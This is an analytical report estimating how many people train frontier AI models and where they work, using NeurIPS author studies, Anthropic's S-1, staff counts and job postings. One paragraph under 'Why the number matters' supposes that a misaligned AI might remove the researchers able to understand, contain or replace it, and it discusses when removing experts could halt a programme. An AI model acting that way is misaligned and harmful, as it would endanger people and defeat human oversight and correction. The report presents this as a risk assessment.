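# Size and geographic concentration of the frontier AI research workforce

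## Who counts as a frontier AI researcher and why the number matters

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a handful of companies and laboratories build such models, according to Epoch AI's tracker *Leading AI companies*, whose latest entries date from November 2026. These frontier developers train their models from scratch, and the people whose technical work goes directly into that training form the frontier training workforce. Official labour statistics have no category for them. Guesses about how many people could do the work run from about a hundred to hundreds of thousands. Losing some experts could stop AI development if the true number is near the low end of that range, but not if it is near the high end.

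### What training a model involves

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model performs well. This process, called a training run, takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Frontier developers disclose little about their own runs, so the fullest accounts come from open projects whose models are less capable than the best. One such account, *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

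The work starts with data. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The K2 team gathered web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and roughly 10 trillion of its tokens were synthetic, or machine-generated. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a smaller project by a team from SII and Xinxu AI. Even that team built six pipelines to clean and sort its raw material, which passed through more than 30 steps and came out as 1,053 subsets. Data work calls for engineers who can process text on that scale and people who can judge which text improves a model and which damages it.

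Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in the data, which gives it most of its knowledge and general command of language. K2's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The people in charge need the mathematics of optimisation (how far to move the parameters at each step, for instance) and skill in designing experiments, because they must settle the main choices on small models before the large run begins. Mistakes are expensive because, as *No Second Run* notes, a full run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours and most projects can afford only one.

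Many developers now add a training stage called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen data and much longer documents. The K2 team used it to increase how much text its model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier models include this stage but that developers have published little on how they build it. This know-how is measurably useful, since mid-training raised the score of one Nvidia model in the paper from 60.7 to 64.5 on a test of repairing real software.

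The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting model is still poorly suited to practical use. Post-training shapes its skills and behaviour. The K2 team made five specialised copies of its largest model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy attempted tasks in a simulated setting, an automatic checker scored the outcome, and training strengthened whatever had led to success. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it on worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. Most of the skill lies in inventing tasks and writing checkers that a model cannot satisfy by cheating.

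Every stage depends on the chip cluster. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for people who already know supercomputers, teaches how to split a model across many chips, save its state at intervals and restart automatically after a failure. Training can still become unstable when the cluster works properly, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on another open model, addresses three kinds of instability. Systems engineers therefore work closely with the researchers who understand the model's internals.

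Evaluation continues throughout development, and it is harder than giving the model a test. Singhal and colleagues found that a model's scores straight after pre-training did not reliably predict how it would perform after post-training, so they gave each version a short, fixed amount of further training before judging it. Doing this work well requires both statistical skill and scepticism.

Few of these problems fall within one speciality. During the SII project, a change in the infrastructure code interacted with the optimiser's settings and caused a fault that appeared in the training measurements. The data, infrastructure, training and evaluation teams each had different evidence, and according to *No Second Run* none of them could have solved the problem alone. That model had only 30 billion parameters, far below the frontier, and a larger project has more parts to keep track of.

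### Four groups and their very different sizes

Four groups of people appear in discussions of "AI researchers", and each is roughly a subset of the one before.

- **Authors of AI research papers.** The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, counts 25,677 authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference, alone.
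- **Staff of frontier developers.** This means everyone on the payroll, including salespeople and lawyers.
- **The frontier training workforce.** These are the people who do the work described above.
- **People who have led a whole training run.** They have carried a frontier model from raw data to a finished system and have made the decisions that cut across teams.

The nesting is only approximate for the broadest groups, because many engineers at frontier developers never publish and many conference authors have never used a large computing cluster. Staff counts can also mislead, since a headline figure may cover a whole company, one division or many temporary workers. *Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording whole companies, AI divisions, single roles and contractors as separate types.

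Labour-market studies mostly count a broader group than any of the last three. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explained in April 2026 that common methods mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. When they applied the centre's older definition, which included whole occupations, they got nearly 28 million, about 54 times as many.

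Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to identify job advertisements for AI development, multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it, and added up the results. About 52% of advertisements for data scientists qualified, compared with 94% of those for machine-learning engineers. The total is accurate only if AI development makes up the same share of jobs as of advertisements in each occupation, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles. The figure of 519,000 is still far too high for a count of frontier AI researchers, since it can include someone who builds a customer-service application on another company's model.

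Other researchers define the group differently. At the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, He and Eckhardt collected American counts ranging from 40,300, for the single official occupation "computer and information research scientists", to 285,235, in a report by the property firm CBRE.

The lowest figure in circulation is that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, around January 2025, attributed it to an AI technologist. This is weak evidence because the technologist is unnamed, the remark is second-hand, and the writer adds that the number has since grown. At the other extreme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed in August 2025 that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could do the work needed to reach superintelligence, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman says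 the AI talent war is a bet* (2025).

Both men could be right, because the technologist was counting people who already knew how to do the job, while Altman was counting people who might be able to do it if hired. The low figure is relevant to how much a programme could lose if experts disappeared, and the high figure to where it might find replacements.

### Tacit knowledge and critical expertise

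How fast a capable newcomer can become a replacement depends on how much of the job is written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from colleagues. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The classic cases come from physics. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, recounts that early builders of the cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, often failed unless they had a student of its inventor on hand, even though the inventor's group had published many papers on it.

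Engineers who run large-scale training jobs watch a curve of the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, which should fall steadily but sometimes spikes. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a guide for these engineers, compares the curve to a heartbeat and says that someone who has studied many of them "develops an intuition" for which spikes will pass and which call for action. According to the guide, engineers very often do not know why a given spike happened, but they recognise the pattern and have usually learned a technique that gets the run to the finish.

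Tacit knowledge differs from a trade secret, such as a recipe for mid-training, which a developer could write down but chooses not to. Such recipes leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three possible routes: gossip between researchers, moves between laboratories and reconstruction from public information. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Tacit knowledge, such as an intuition for loss curves, spreads more slowly because newcomers have to sit through some training runs to acquire it.

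It also tends to shrink with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that at first only one gifted technician per laboratory could get to work. Now any laboratory can buy a machine that does it. Something similar is happening in AI. The K2 team released its code, training logs and 380 intermediate versions of its models. The SII team tried to turn decisions that engineers once made by feel into recorded procedures with scores. It is hard to know from outside how far frontier developers have done the same internally.

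Critical expertise is a narrower idea. It means skill whose loss would stop a programme, or badly delay it, until a replacement was found. A tacit skill is not critical if forty people on the team share it, and a skill that isn't especially tacit can be critical if, for example, only one person understands a piece of software and never documented it. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not halt a secret nuclear weapons programme, but would cause more early failures, raise costs and make the programme take longer. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, the quantity to estimate is the length of the delay.

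### Measuring concentration

Geographic concentration is the degree to which a workforce gathers in a few countries or metropolitan areas. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest places, such as the top three cities. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the workforce is split among those three.

The Herfindahl index deals with that. Take each place's share of the workforce, square it, and add up the squares:

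H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The index equals 1 when everyone works in one place and 1/n when n places have equal shares.

Suppose two fields each have 1,000 researchers in five cities. In field A the cities hold 700, 100, 100, 50 and 50 people. In field B they hold 300, 300, 300, 50 and 50. The top three cities have 90% of the researchers in both fields, so the simple measure cannot tell them apart. The Herfindahl index can:

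- Field A: 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.515
- Field B: 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.275

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized places that would produce the same index value, about 1.9 for field A and 3.6 for field B. Without its largest city, field A would lose 70% of its people and field B would lose 30%.

The index depends on whether it is calculated by city or by country. If two of field B's three large cities are in one country, the other large city is in a second and the two small cities are in a third, the national shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the index rises to 0.46 even though no one has moved. An index for countries is therefore a poor guide to concentration among cities. The index also doesn't measure the size of the workforce, so a field of ten people and a field of a hundred thousand can have the same score.

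### Why the number matters

Removal of expertise means a programme's loss of skilled people from any cause, including recruitment by rivals, emigration, legal bans, arrest and killing. Recruitment is the usual cause. According to Ma, Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Staff can also threaten to leave. Brookings mentions AI employees who threatened to quit together after their board dismissed the chief executive, and who got him back.

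Hostile actors could also remove researchers. A state might target a rival's AI programme, and a violent group might target the whole field. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might instead want to weaken human resistance by removing the people best able to understand, contain or replace it. These targets would overlap, because the skills used to train a model also help in finding out what is wrong with it. A government needs the same estimates whether it fears an attack, wants to protect its AI programme or wants to avoid depending on a few employees.

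Removing experts could stop a programme only if they are few, concentrated in a few places, and impossible to replace in time.

The number of people with the critical expertise depends on who can lead a frontier training run. If only people who have already led an entire run can lead another, the number is small. If experienced members of the training workforce can also do it, the number is many times larger. A count of conference authors or of all AI developers measures neither group.

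Geographic concentration matters because a single law, war or disaster can affect a large share of the experts at once. Concentration in a few organisations matters too. If several developers each have a complete team and one collapses, another takes the lead and the field continues.

Replacement is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on both how quickly a programme can replace researchers and how quickly its rivals advance. Brookings points out that many of these jobs call for doctorates, which take years to earn. But a programme can also promote from within, hire from competitors, work from written records and, increasingly, give research tasks to AI systems. What counts as "in time" depends on how close the competition is. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in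 cyber capabilities. A developer that lost a year while its rivals kept working could therefore fall behind models that are free to download.

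## What conference papers show about where researchers work

People who publish research papers are the broadest of the four groups described above and the easiest to count, because every paper lists its authors and their employers. Many claims about which country has the best AI researchers come from one series of studies of papers from a single conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The series was started by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in the United States, which closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang then continued it at Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their September 2026 edition, they found that more top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States.

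That is probably true of people who publish at NeurIPS. It is a much poorer guide to who trains frontier models.

### Three editions of one study

The first full edition, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), covered the 2019 conference and described an American lead that depended on immigration. Nearly 60% of the authors worked at American institutions, about six times the share at Chinese ones. People with undergraduate degrees from other countries wrote two-thirds of the papers from American institutions. China was already the largest source of authors, but most of those authors had left the country.

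MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. The United States still led, and by a wide margin among roughly the top 2% of authors. The share of researchers working outside their home country had fallen by 13 percentage points to 42%.

For the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Ma and Yang started with 25,677 authors and traced the careers of 10,280 of them. Researchers enter their own career histories in OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process these histories and that people checked the results.

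In the table, "Chinese graduates" are researchers who took their first degree in China, whatever their nationality.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Researchers in the sample | 675 | about 3,150 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | nearly 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates, as a share of the sample | 29% | 46% | 57% |
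| Chinese graduates who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

Most of the raw counts behind the last two columns come from a report in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제, *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). The 2022 sample size is inferred from the 1,460 Chinese graduates in it. In 2025, Europe employed 6.9% of the sample, South Korea 4.7%, the United Kingdom 3.0% and Singapore 2.6%.

The retention rate is the share of researchers educated in a country who go on to work there. The United States had the highest in 2025, at 89%, followed by South Korea at 77%, China at 69% and Europe at 60%.

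The ranking of institutions changed even more. In 2022 Google came first, Microsoft and Meta were in the top ten, and eight of the ten were American. In 2025 Peking University came first, Tsinghua University second and South Korea's KAIST third. Five of the top ten were Chinese universities, and the only company was Google, in seventh place.

The leading country changed, but researchers remained about as concentrated as before. Those working in China and the United States made up 73.5% of the sample in 2022 and 74.8% in 2025. With Europe counted as a single country, the Herfindahl index for 2025 was about 0.29, the same as if researchers were divided equally among three or four countries. The two leading countries alone contributed 0.289 to the index in 2022, so the total was about the same that year.

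There is less evidence at the city level. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the affiliations on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as hubs. They also noticed that many leading authors now hold university and company posts at the same time, which makes where someone works less clear-cut than a table of percentages suggests.

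### How the United States gains people while its share falls

Ma and Yang give the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, so they do not measure one year's migration. The American figure is the 2,300 people in the sample who took a first degree elsewhere and now work in the United States, minus the 155 who did the reverse. For China, the same calculation is 118 minus 1,847.

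The raw counts confirm this reading. Of the 5,903 Chinese graduates in the sample, 1,847 work abroad, which leaves 4,056. Adding the 118 who came from elsewhere gives 4,174, the number working in China. The "flow" for 2025 therefore includes someone who left Beijing for Boston in 2005.

A country has a net gain when it employs more of these researchers than it educated. The United States educated 1,369 of the researchers in the sample and employs 3,514. It could keep that surplus for decades while its share of the field shrank, if the number of researchers elsewhere grew faster.

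NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same pace, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% and the number working in China more than tripled.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that between the 2022 and 2025 samples, the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2% and the Chinese share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. Chinese graduates working in the United States fell from 14.7% of the sample to 12.2%, which accounts for only 2.5 of the 12.2 points that the United States lost. The other 9.7 points came from US-based researchers with degrees from other countries or from American universities, whose graduates fell from 19.8% of the sample to 13.3%.

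About half of China's rise comes from more Chinese graduates being in the sample, and the rest comes from a larger fraction of them working in China.

None of this amounts to an exodus from American laboratories. Chinese graduates' share of the American group rose four percentage points, to about 36%. There were still 30 Chinese graduates working in the United States for every American graduate working in China, down from 46 in 2022. Of 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who then worked at American institutions, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

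It is less certain why more Chinese graduates stay. Ma and Yang point to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. Ma also said that pay at Chinese companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). These explanations are reasonable, but comparing researchers' first degrees with their present jobs cannot test them. The recent AI boom also seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, because China's retention rate rose by 23 points between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and by 12 points over the next three years. The 2019 figure rests on only about 200 Chinese graduates, so its margin of error is roughly seven points either way, which is too small to reverse the pattern.

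### First degrees, samples and students

MacroPolo acknowledged early on that a first degree is an imperfect stand-in for origin. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), its study of the 2018 conference, used the location of an author's high school where possible. When that was unknown, an author who grew up in China but took a first degree in the United States counted as American. The first-degree proxy affects the retention rates and migration figures, but not the comparison of 41% with 34%, which depends only on where people work now. It would mislead a government trying to predict the effect of a visa ban, because visas depend on citizenship, which the studies do not record.

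The older data has two other problems, according to the same notes. MacroPolo assigned researchers to countries by their employer's headquarters, so a scientist at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. The 2019 edition's figure of nearly 60% at American institutions was also based on headquarters, so the starting point of the American decline is somewhat too high. MacroPolo also left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they had studied. If the later random samples had the same gap, a little of China's rise since then comes from better records.

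The sampling method changed for 2025. Earlier editions drew authors at random and looked up their careers, while Ma and Yang used every author whose undergraduate and graduate history they could establish, about 40% of the total. The much larger sample makes chance errors tiny, but it does not remove bias. Established professors, for instance, might be underrepresented because they leave old degrees off their profiles, while doctoral students list all of theirs.

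China's rapid rise is well supported, but its lead in 2025 is less so because 60% of authors were not traced. In the traced sample, China leads the United States by 660 people. The two countries would be level overall if the United States led by just 4.3 percentage points among the 15,397 untraced authors. To restore its 19-point lead of 2022, the United States would have to lead by about 36 points among the untraced authors, and there is no evidence of a gap that large.

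A separate analysis by *The Economist* partially checks Carnegie's figures. It found that 51% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. These figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives nearly the same figures but describes the group as presenting researchers. The trend matches Carnegie's, but the 2025 share is about six points below Carnegie's 57%, which could come from a different definition or from too many Chinese graduates among the authors with complete profiles.

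Students are a bigger problem for anyone interested in the frontier training workforce. The 2019 edition counted graduate students as working wherever they studied. It did not state how many there were, but its visa scenarios imply their share. MacroPolo calculated that sending home every international student would remove just over 60% of the AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of all its AI researchers, so students must have made up a little under a third of the American total.

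Ma and Yang kept the earlier methodology, so the 2025 sample presumably also includes students, and probably a great many, since universities fill nine of the top ten places. A doctoral student in Shanghai who is still training to join the workforce raises China's retention rate today and may take a job in California next year.

The label "top 20%" comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. The conference selects papers rather than individual researchers, and as submissions multiply, the same acceptance rate admits many more people. The 5,823 papers of 2025 average more than four authors each, some of whom did the central work while others helped with one experiment. Ma and Yang call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, which seems to overstate how selective a group of 25,677 is.

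### Developers that publish less

Frontier developers used to be among the most prolific publishers in AI, but several kinds of evidence suggest they now publish less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of five AI conferences, found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. The paper suggests the remaining industry submissions may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds.

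*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measured funding instead of authorship and found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen 14% since 2020.

Both studies cover companies in general, not just frontier developers. The Information reported in June 2026 that a technology founder was urging academics to publish more openly in response to frontier AI companies releasing less of their research. This is a journalist's description, not a count, so the size of the cutback is uncertain.

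The work that companies do release often isn't formally published. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that 23.2% of the academic studies in its sample went on to full publication, compared with 14.3% of studies by mixed teams and 4.7% of industry studies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

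Researchers drop out of the NeurIPS data when they stop publishing, even if they haven't moved, or when they leave a university for a developer that publishes little. If most of the developers that now publish less are American, this lowers the measured American share. It also raises China's measured retention rate, because a Chinese graduate who stops publishing at a company in California is no longer counted among those who left.

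Researchers at the frontier developers who don't publish could account for China's narrow lead, but they can hardly account for most of the shift since 2022. For the United States to match China in 2025, the full list of authors would need about 1,650 more people working there. The large American developers could plausibly employ that many researchers who would publish if they were allowed to. Returning the American share to 46.4% would take nearly 5,900 more people, an increase of two-thirds in the American total. For China's retention rate to return to its 2022 level, the number of Chinese graduates in the United States would have to double.

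It may also explain some of the change at the top of the institutional ranking, though less than Google's fall might suggest. The conference had twice as many papers, so a company that published as much as before would still have dropped behind fast-growing universities.

### From publishing papers to training models

Whether China or the United States leads, and by how much, depends on what is counted. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese lead of more than three to one. Among the traced NeurIPS authors, China's lead is 1.2 to one. The United States leads in notable AI models by about 1.7 to one in both of Stanford HAI's counts. Its report lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models in 2025, while its web page, *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35.

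A country with more chips or money can produce more models without having more researchers. But if NeurIPS authorship were a good proxy for the frontier training workforce, authorship and model counts ought to match more closely across countries.

Chinese degrees were much less common among contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 than among NeurIPS authors working in the United States. *The Economist* found that 15% of the GPT-5 contributors held at least one degree from a Chinese university. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors have a Chinese first degree, so at least that proportion have a Chinese degree of some kind. Other developers' teams may be more like the NeurIPS authors. A leaked list reportedly showed that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

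NeurIPS is better evidence about who could replace the researchers now at frontier developers. People who publish there work on model capabilities, efficient computation and ways of adapting and compressing models, which is useful preparation for a job at such a developer. The conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the pool developers can recruit from has grown quickly. Three-quarters of that pool is in two rival countries.

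## What company filings and job postings show about staff numbers

Staff numbers include researchers who no longer publish and are therefore missing from conference data, but they also include many employees whose work doesn't involve training models. Anthropic, the developer with the most detailed figures, had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, of whom about 640 to 3,000 were probably part of the frontier training workforce. Similar reasoning for the other developers gives a worldwide total of roughly 3,400 to 26,000 people, and about 10,000 is a reasonable middle guess.

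### Headcounts at the main developers

Anthropic's staff figures are the most reliable because they come from an S-1, the registration a company must file to sell shares to the public in the United States. Investors can sue if an S-1 misleads them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for its accuracy, so the figures still depend on the company's own records. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the commission on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

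Earlier reports fit this history. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, that Anthropic had 300 staff, up from 85 at the start of the same year, apparently 2023. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Anthropic's chief executive said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring. The slowdown did not last, and the workforce grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, doubling about every eight and a half months.

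OpenAI's total is less certain. The company reportedly planned to have 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, but companies often miss hiring targets. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports a firm number for one small part of the company: an average of 110 staff in the British subsidiary's accounts for 2025. If the office was growing, the year-end total was higher than this average.

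Some Chinese developers are far smaller. Moonshot had just over 300 employees in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), although the figure appears in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. DeepSeek had 150 and wanted to hire 52 more, according to VnExpress's *China struggles to fill AI jobs as tech boom intensifies recruitment*. That article seems to date from early 2025, so its count is probably too low by now. Even without a list of job titles, these totals set an upper limit on how many employees train each company's models.

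It is harder to estimate the size of the model-training teams at China's internet giants. Caixin puts these companies' staff in the tens of thousands, but total headcount is almost no guide to how many people train models. The same problem applies to Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### Why two staff totals may not be comparable

Epoch AI compiles staff counts for frontier developers from company statements, remarks by executives and employees, and press reports, which often rely on insiders or leaked documents. It aims to count only full-time, permanent staff, not part-time data contractors, and rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely" based on the source and how specific the report is. It warns that no single data point is completely reliable.

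Published staff counts differ partly because some are out of date. Epoch AI notes in its work on revenue per employee that a count in the press today may be months old. It updated old counts by assuming that each company had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. If a company triples in a year, a count from six months ago is more than 40% too low. An undated page from TrueUp, a tracker of technology jobs, lists 4,000 employees at Anthropic, while Contrary Research lists 1,097 in 2025, and both counts could have been correct when they were recorded.

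Staff totals also depend on which parts of a company are counted. For a company with many other businesses, Epoch counts the main AI division, such as Google DeepMind. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's Gemini models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hire their own salespeople. A DeepMind total therefore leaves out sales jobs that an Anthropic total includes. It can also miss Google employees who work on AI in other divisions. Totals for Meta's AI division have the same problems, and a total for all of SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, would include people who build rockets.

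Developers also differ in how much work they do in-house. In March 2026 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was advertising 27 jobs in human data, which involves labelling and writing examples for models to learn from. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated jobs like these at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and explain that other developers tend to outsource the work or advertise it less openly. Two companies with identical research teams could therefore report different staff totals if only one employs its own labellers.

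It makes sense to leave out Anthropic's business staff when comparing the company with a research division. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study, examines how AI has changed work there. Its data include employment records, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account in the Chinese financial press. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that technical departments' share of the staff fell from 61% to 56%. With 5,300 employees, a 56% share is about 2,970 people.

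Anthropic's technical departments grew even as their share of the staff fell. According to the study, as quoted by Token Runner, the company tripled in size within a year. If technical departments made up 61% of the staff when the company was a third of its present size, they had about 1,080 people then and have nearly three times as many now. They still accounted for more than half of the net growth, but sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. Anthropic also attributes some of the change to coding tools that let non-technical employees build software, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

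The technical staff are becoming more senior. Since early 2025, the junior share has fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In an April 2026 survey quoted by Token Runner, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Senior recruits can contribute sooner than beginners, which helps a developer replace people quickly. But if most developers hire few beginners, the field will have fewer experienced people to recruit from in a few years.

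### What job postings can and cannot measure

Few developers publish a breakdown like Anthropic's, so analysts often turn to job advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at several leading developers in early March 2026 and sorted them by type of work. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related "go-to-market" roles made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from openings for technical staff who help customers use AI, such as engineers who work with a client to install it. These staff may write code full-time without working on training runs.

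The percentages describe fairly small numbers of advertisements. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its total, so it must have been advertising about 700 roles. Around 50 of those were in research and nearly 200 in go-to-market. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics. With the chip jobs, these add up to 43, almost as many as in research, although the categories may overlap. An engineer designing a camera for a portable device counts as technical staff but does not help train a frontier model.

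Multiplying a company's headcount by the research share of its job openings gives an accurate count of its researchers only if the company is hiring in the same proportions as its existing staff. A company that is changing direction does not hire that way. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, and decides to build a sales force. It advertises 300 jobs, of which 30 are in research. Research makes up 10% of the openings but 40% of the staff. Once every job is filled, 430 of its 1,300 employees, or 33%, are researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards sales, so research probably makes up a smaller share of their openings than of their staff.

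Job postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring because, as Denain and Hutcheson note, one listing for a research engineer might produce one hire, ten hires or none. Some listings stay up for years. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-advertisement archive FirstIn, counted 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026, including one research position that had been open for 3.2 years. All ten of the longest-running listings were technical. OpenAI may have been unable to find suitable people, in which case a count of openings overstates research hiring, or it may use a standing advertisement to hire many researchers over time, in which case the count understates it.

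Later counts show a similar pattern to the March figures but are not a continuation of them. TrueUp lists 406 openings at Anthropic, including 26 (6%) in research, 148 in software engineering and 49 in sales. Its page probably dates from around the middle of 2026, since it gives a staff total of 4,000. The research share appears to be half of what Denain and Hutcheson found, but the two sources sort jobs differently. TrueUp puts only 12% of openings in sales, compared with 31% in go-to-market in March, and Anthropic is unlikely to have abandoned its sales drive within a few months. TrueUp may count many customer-facing engineers under software.

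A better test would follow the same advertisements over time. Epoch AI maintains a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. Such a record can show when a listing appears and disappears, and so distinguish new hiring from old listings that nobody has removed. It cannot show how many people the company hired through each listing.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) used advertisements to infer what Chinese developers are trying to do. Job postings are most useful for revealing plans that companies keep quiet, and much less useful for estimating how many people already work there.

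### A worked estimate of the frontier training workforce

This estimate starts with Anthropic because both its headcount and its technical share are known. Multiplying 5,300 employees by the 12% research share of openings gives about 640 people. This is too low because openings are biased towards sales, and because it leaves out systems engineers who keep training runs going but do not have research titles. Using the 56% technical share instead gives 2,970, or 2,650 assuming a share of 50%. That range is too high, since technical departments also include people who build products, maintain internal software or protect the company's network.

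The true number should lie between the two. A reasonable middle figure is a quarter of the staff, about 1,330 people, which would mean that a little under half of the technical staff work on training. No published count directly supports this estimate, which is a judgement about how a company with a large product business divides its engineers.

Extending the estimate to the rest of the field takes more assumptions:

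- **OpenAI.** The low case gives it the same headcount as Anthropic, 5,300, and the 7% research share of its own openings. The high case uses the reported target of 8,000 and Anthropic's technical share of 56%. The middle case takes a headcount halfway between the two, 6,650, and a quarter of the staff.
- **Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.** Each has a training workforce equal to the average of Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the same case.
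- **China.** Epoch refers to six leading Chinese AI companies. They have an average of 100 training staff each in the low case, 400 in the middle case and 1,000 in the high case. The middle figure would fit, for example, four start-ups with 200 each and two internet companies with 800 each.
- **Europe and elsewhere.** Three further developers have 100, 200 or 500 training staff each.

| Developers | Low | Middle | High |
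|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 640 | 1,330 | 2,970 |
| OpenAI | 370 | 1,660 | 4,480 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | 1,515 | 4,485 | 11,175 |
| Six Chinese developers | 600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Three developers in Europe and elsewhere | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Total | 3,425 | 10,475 | 26,125 |

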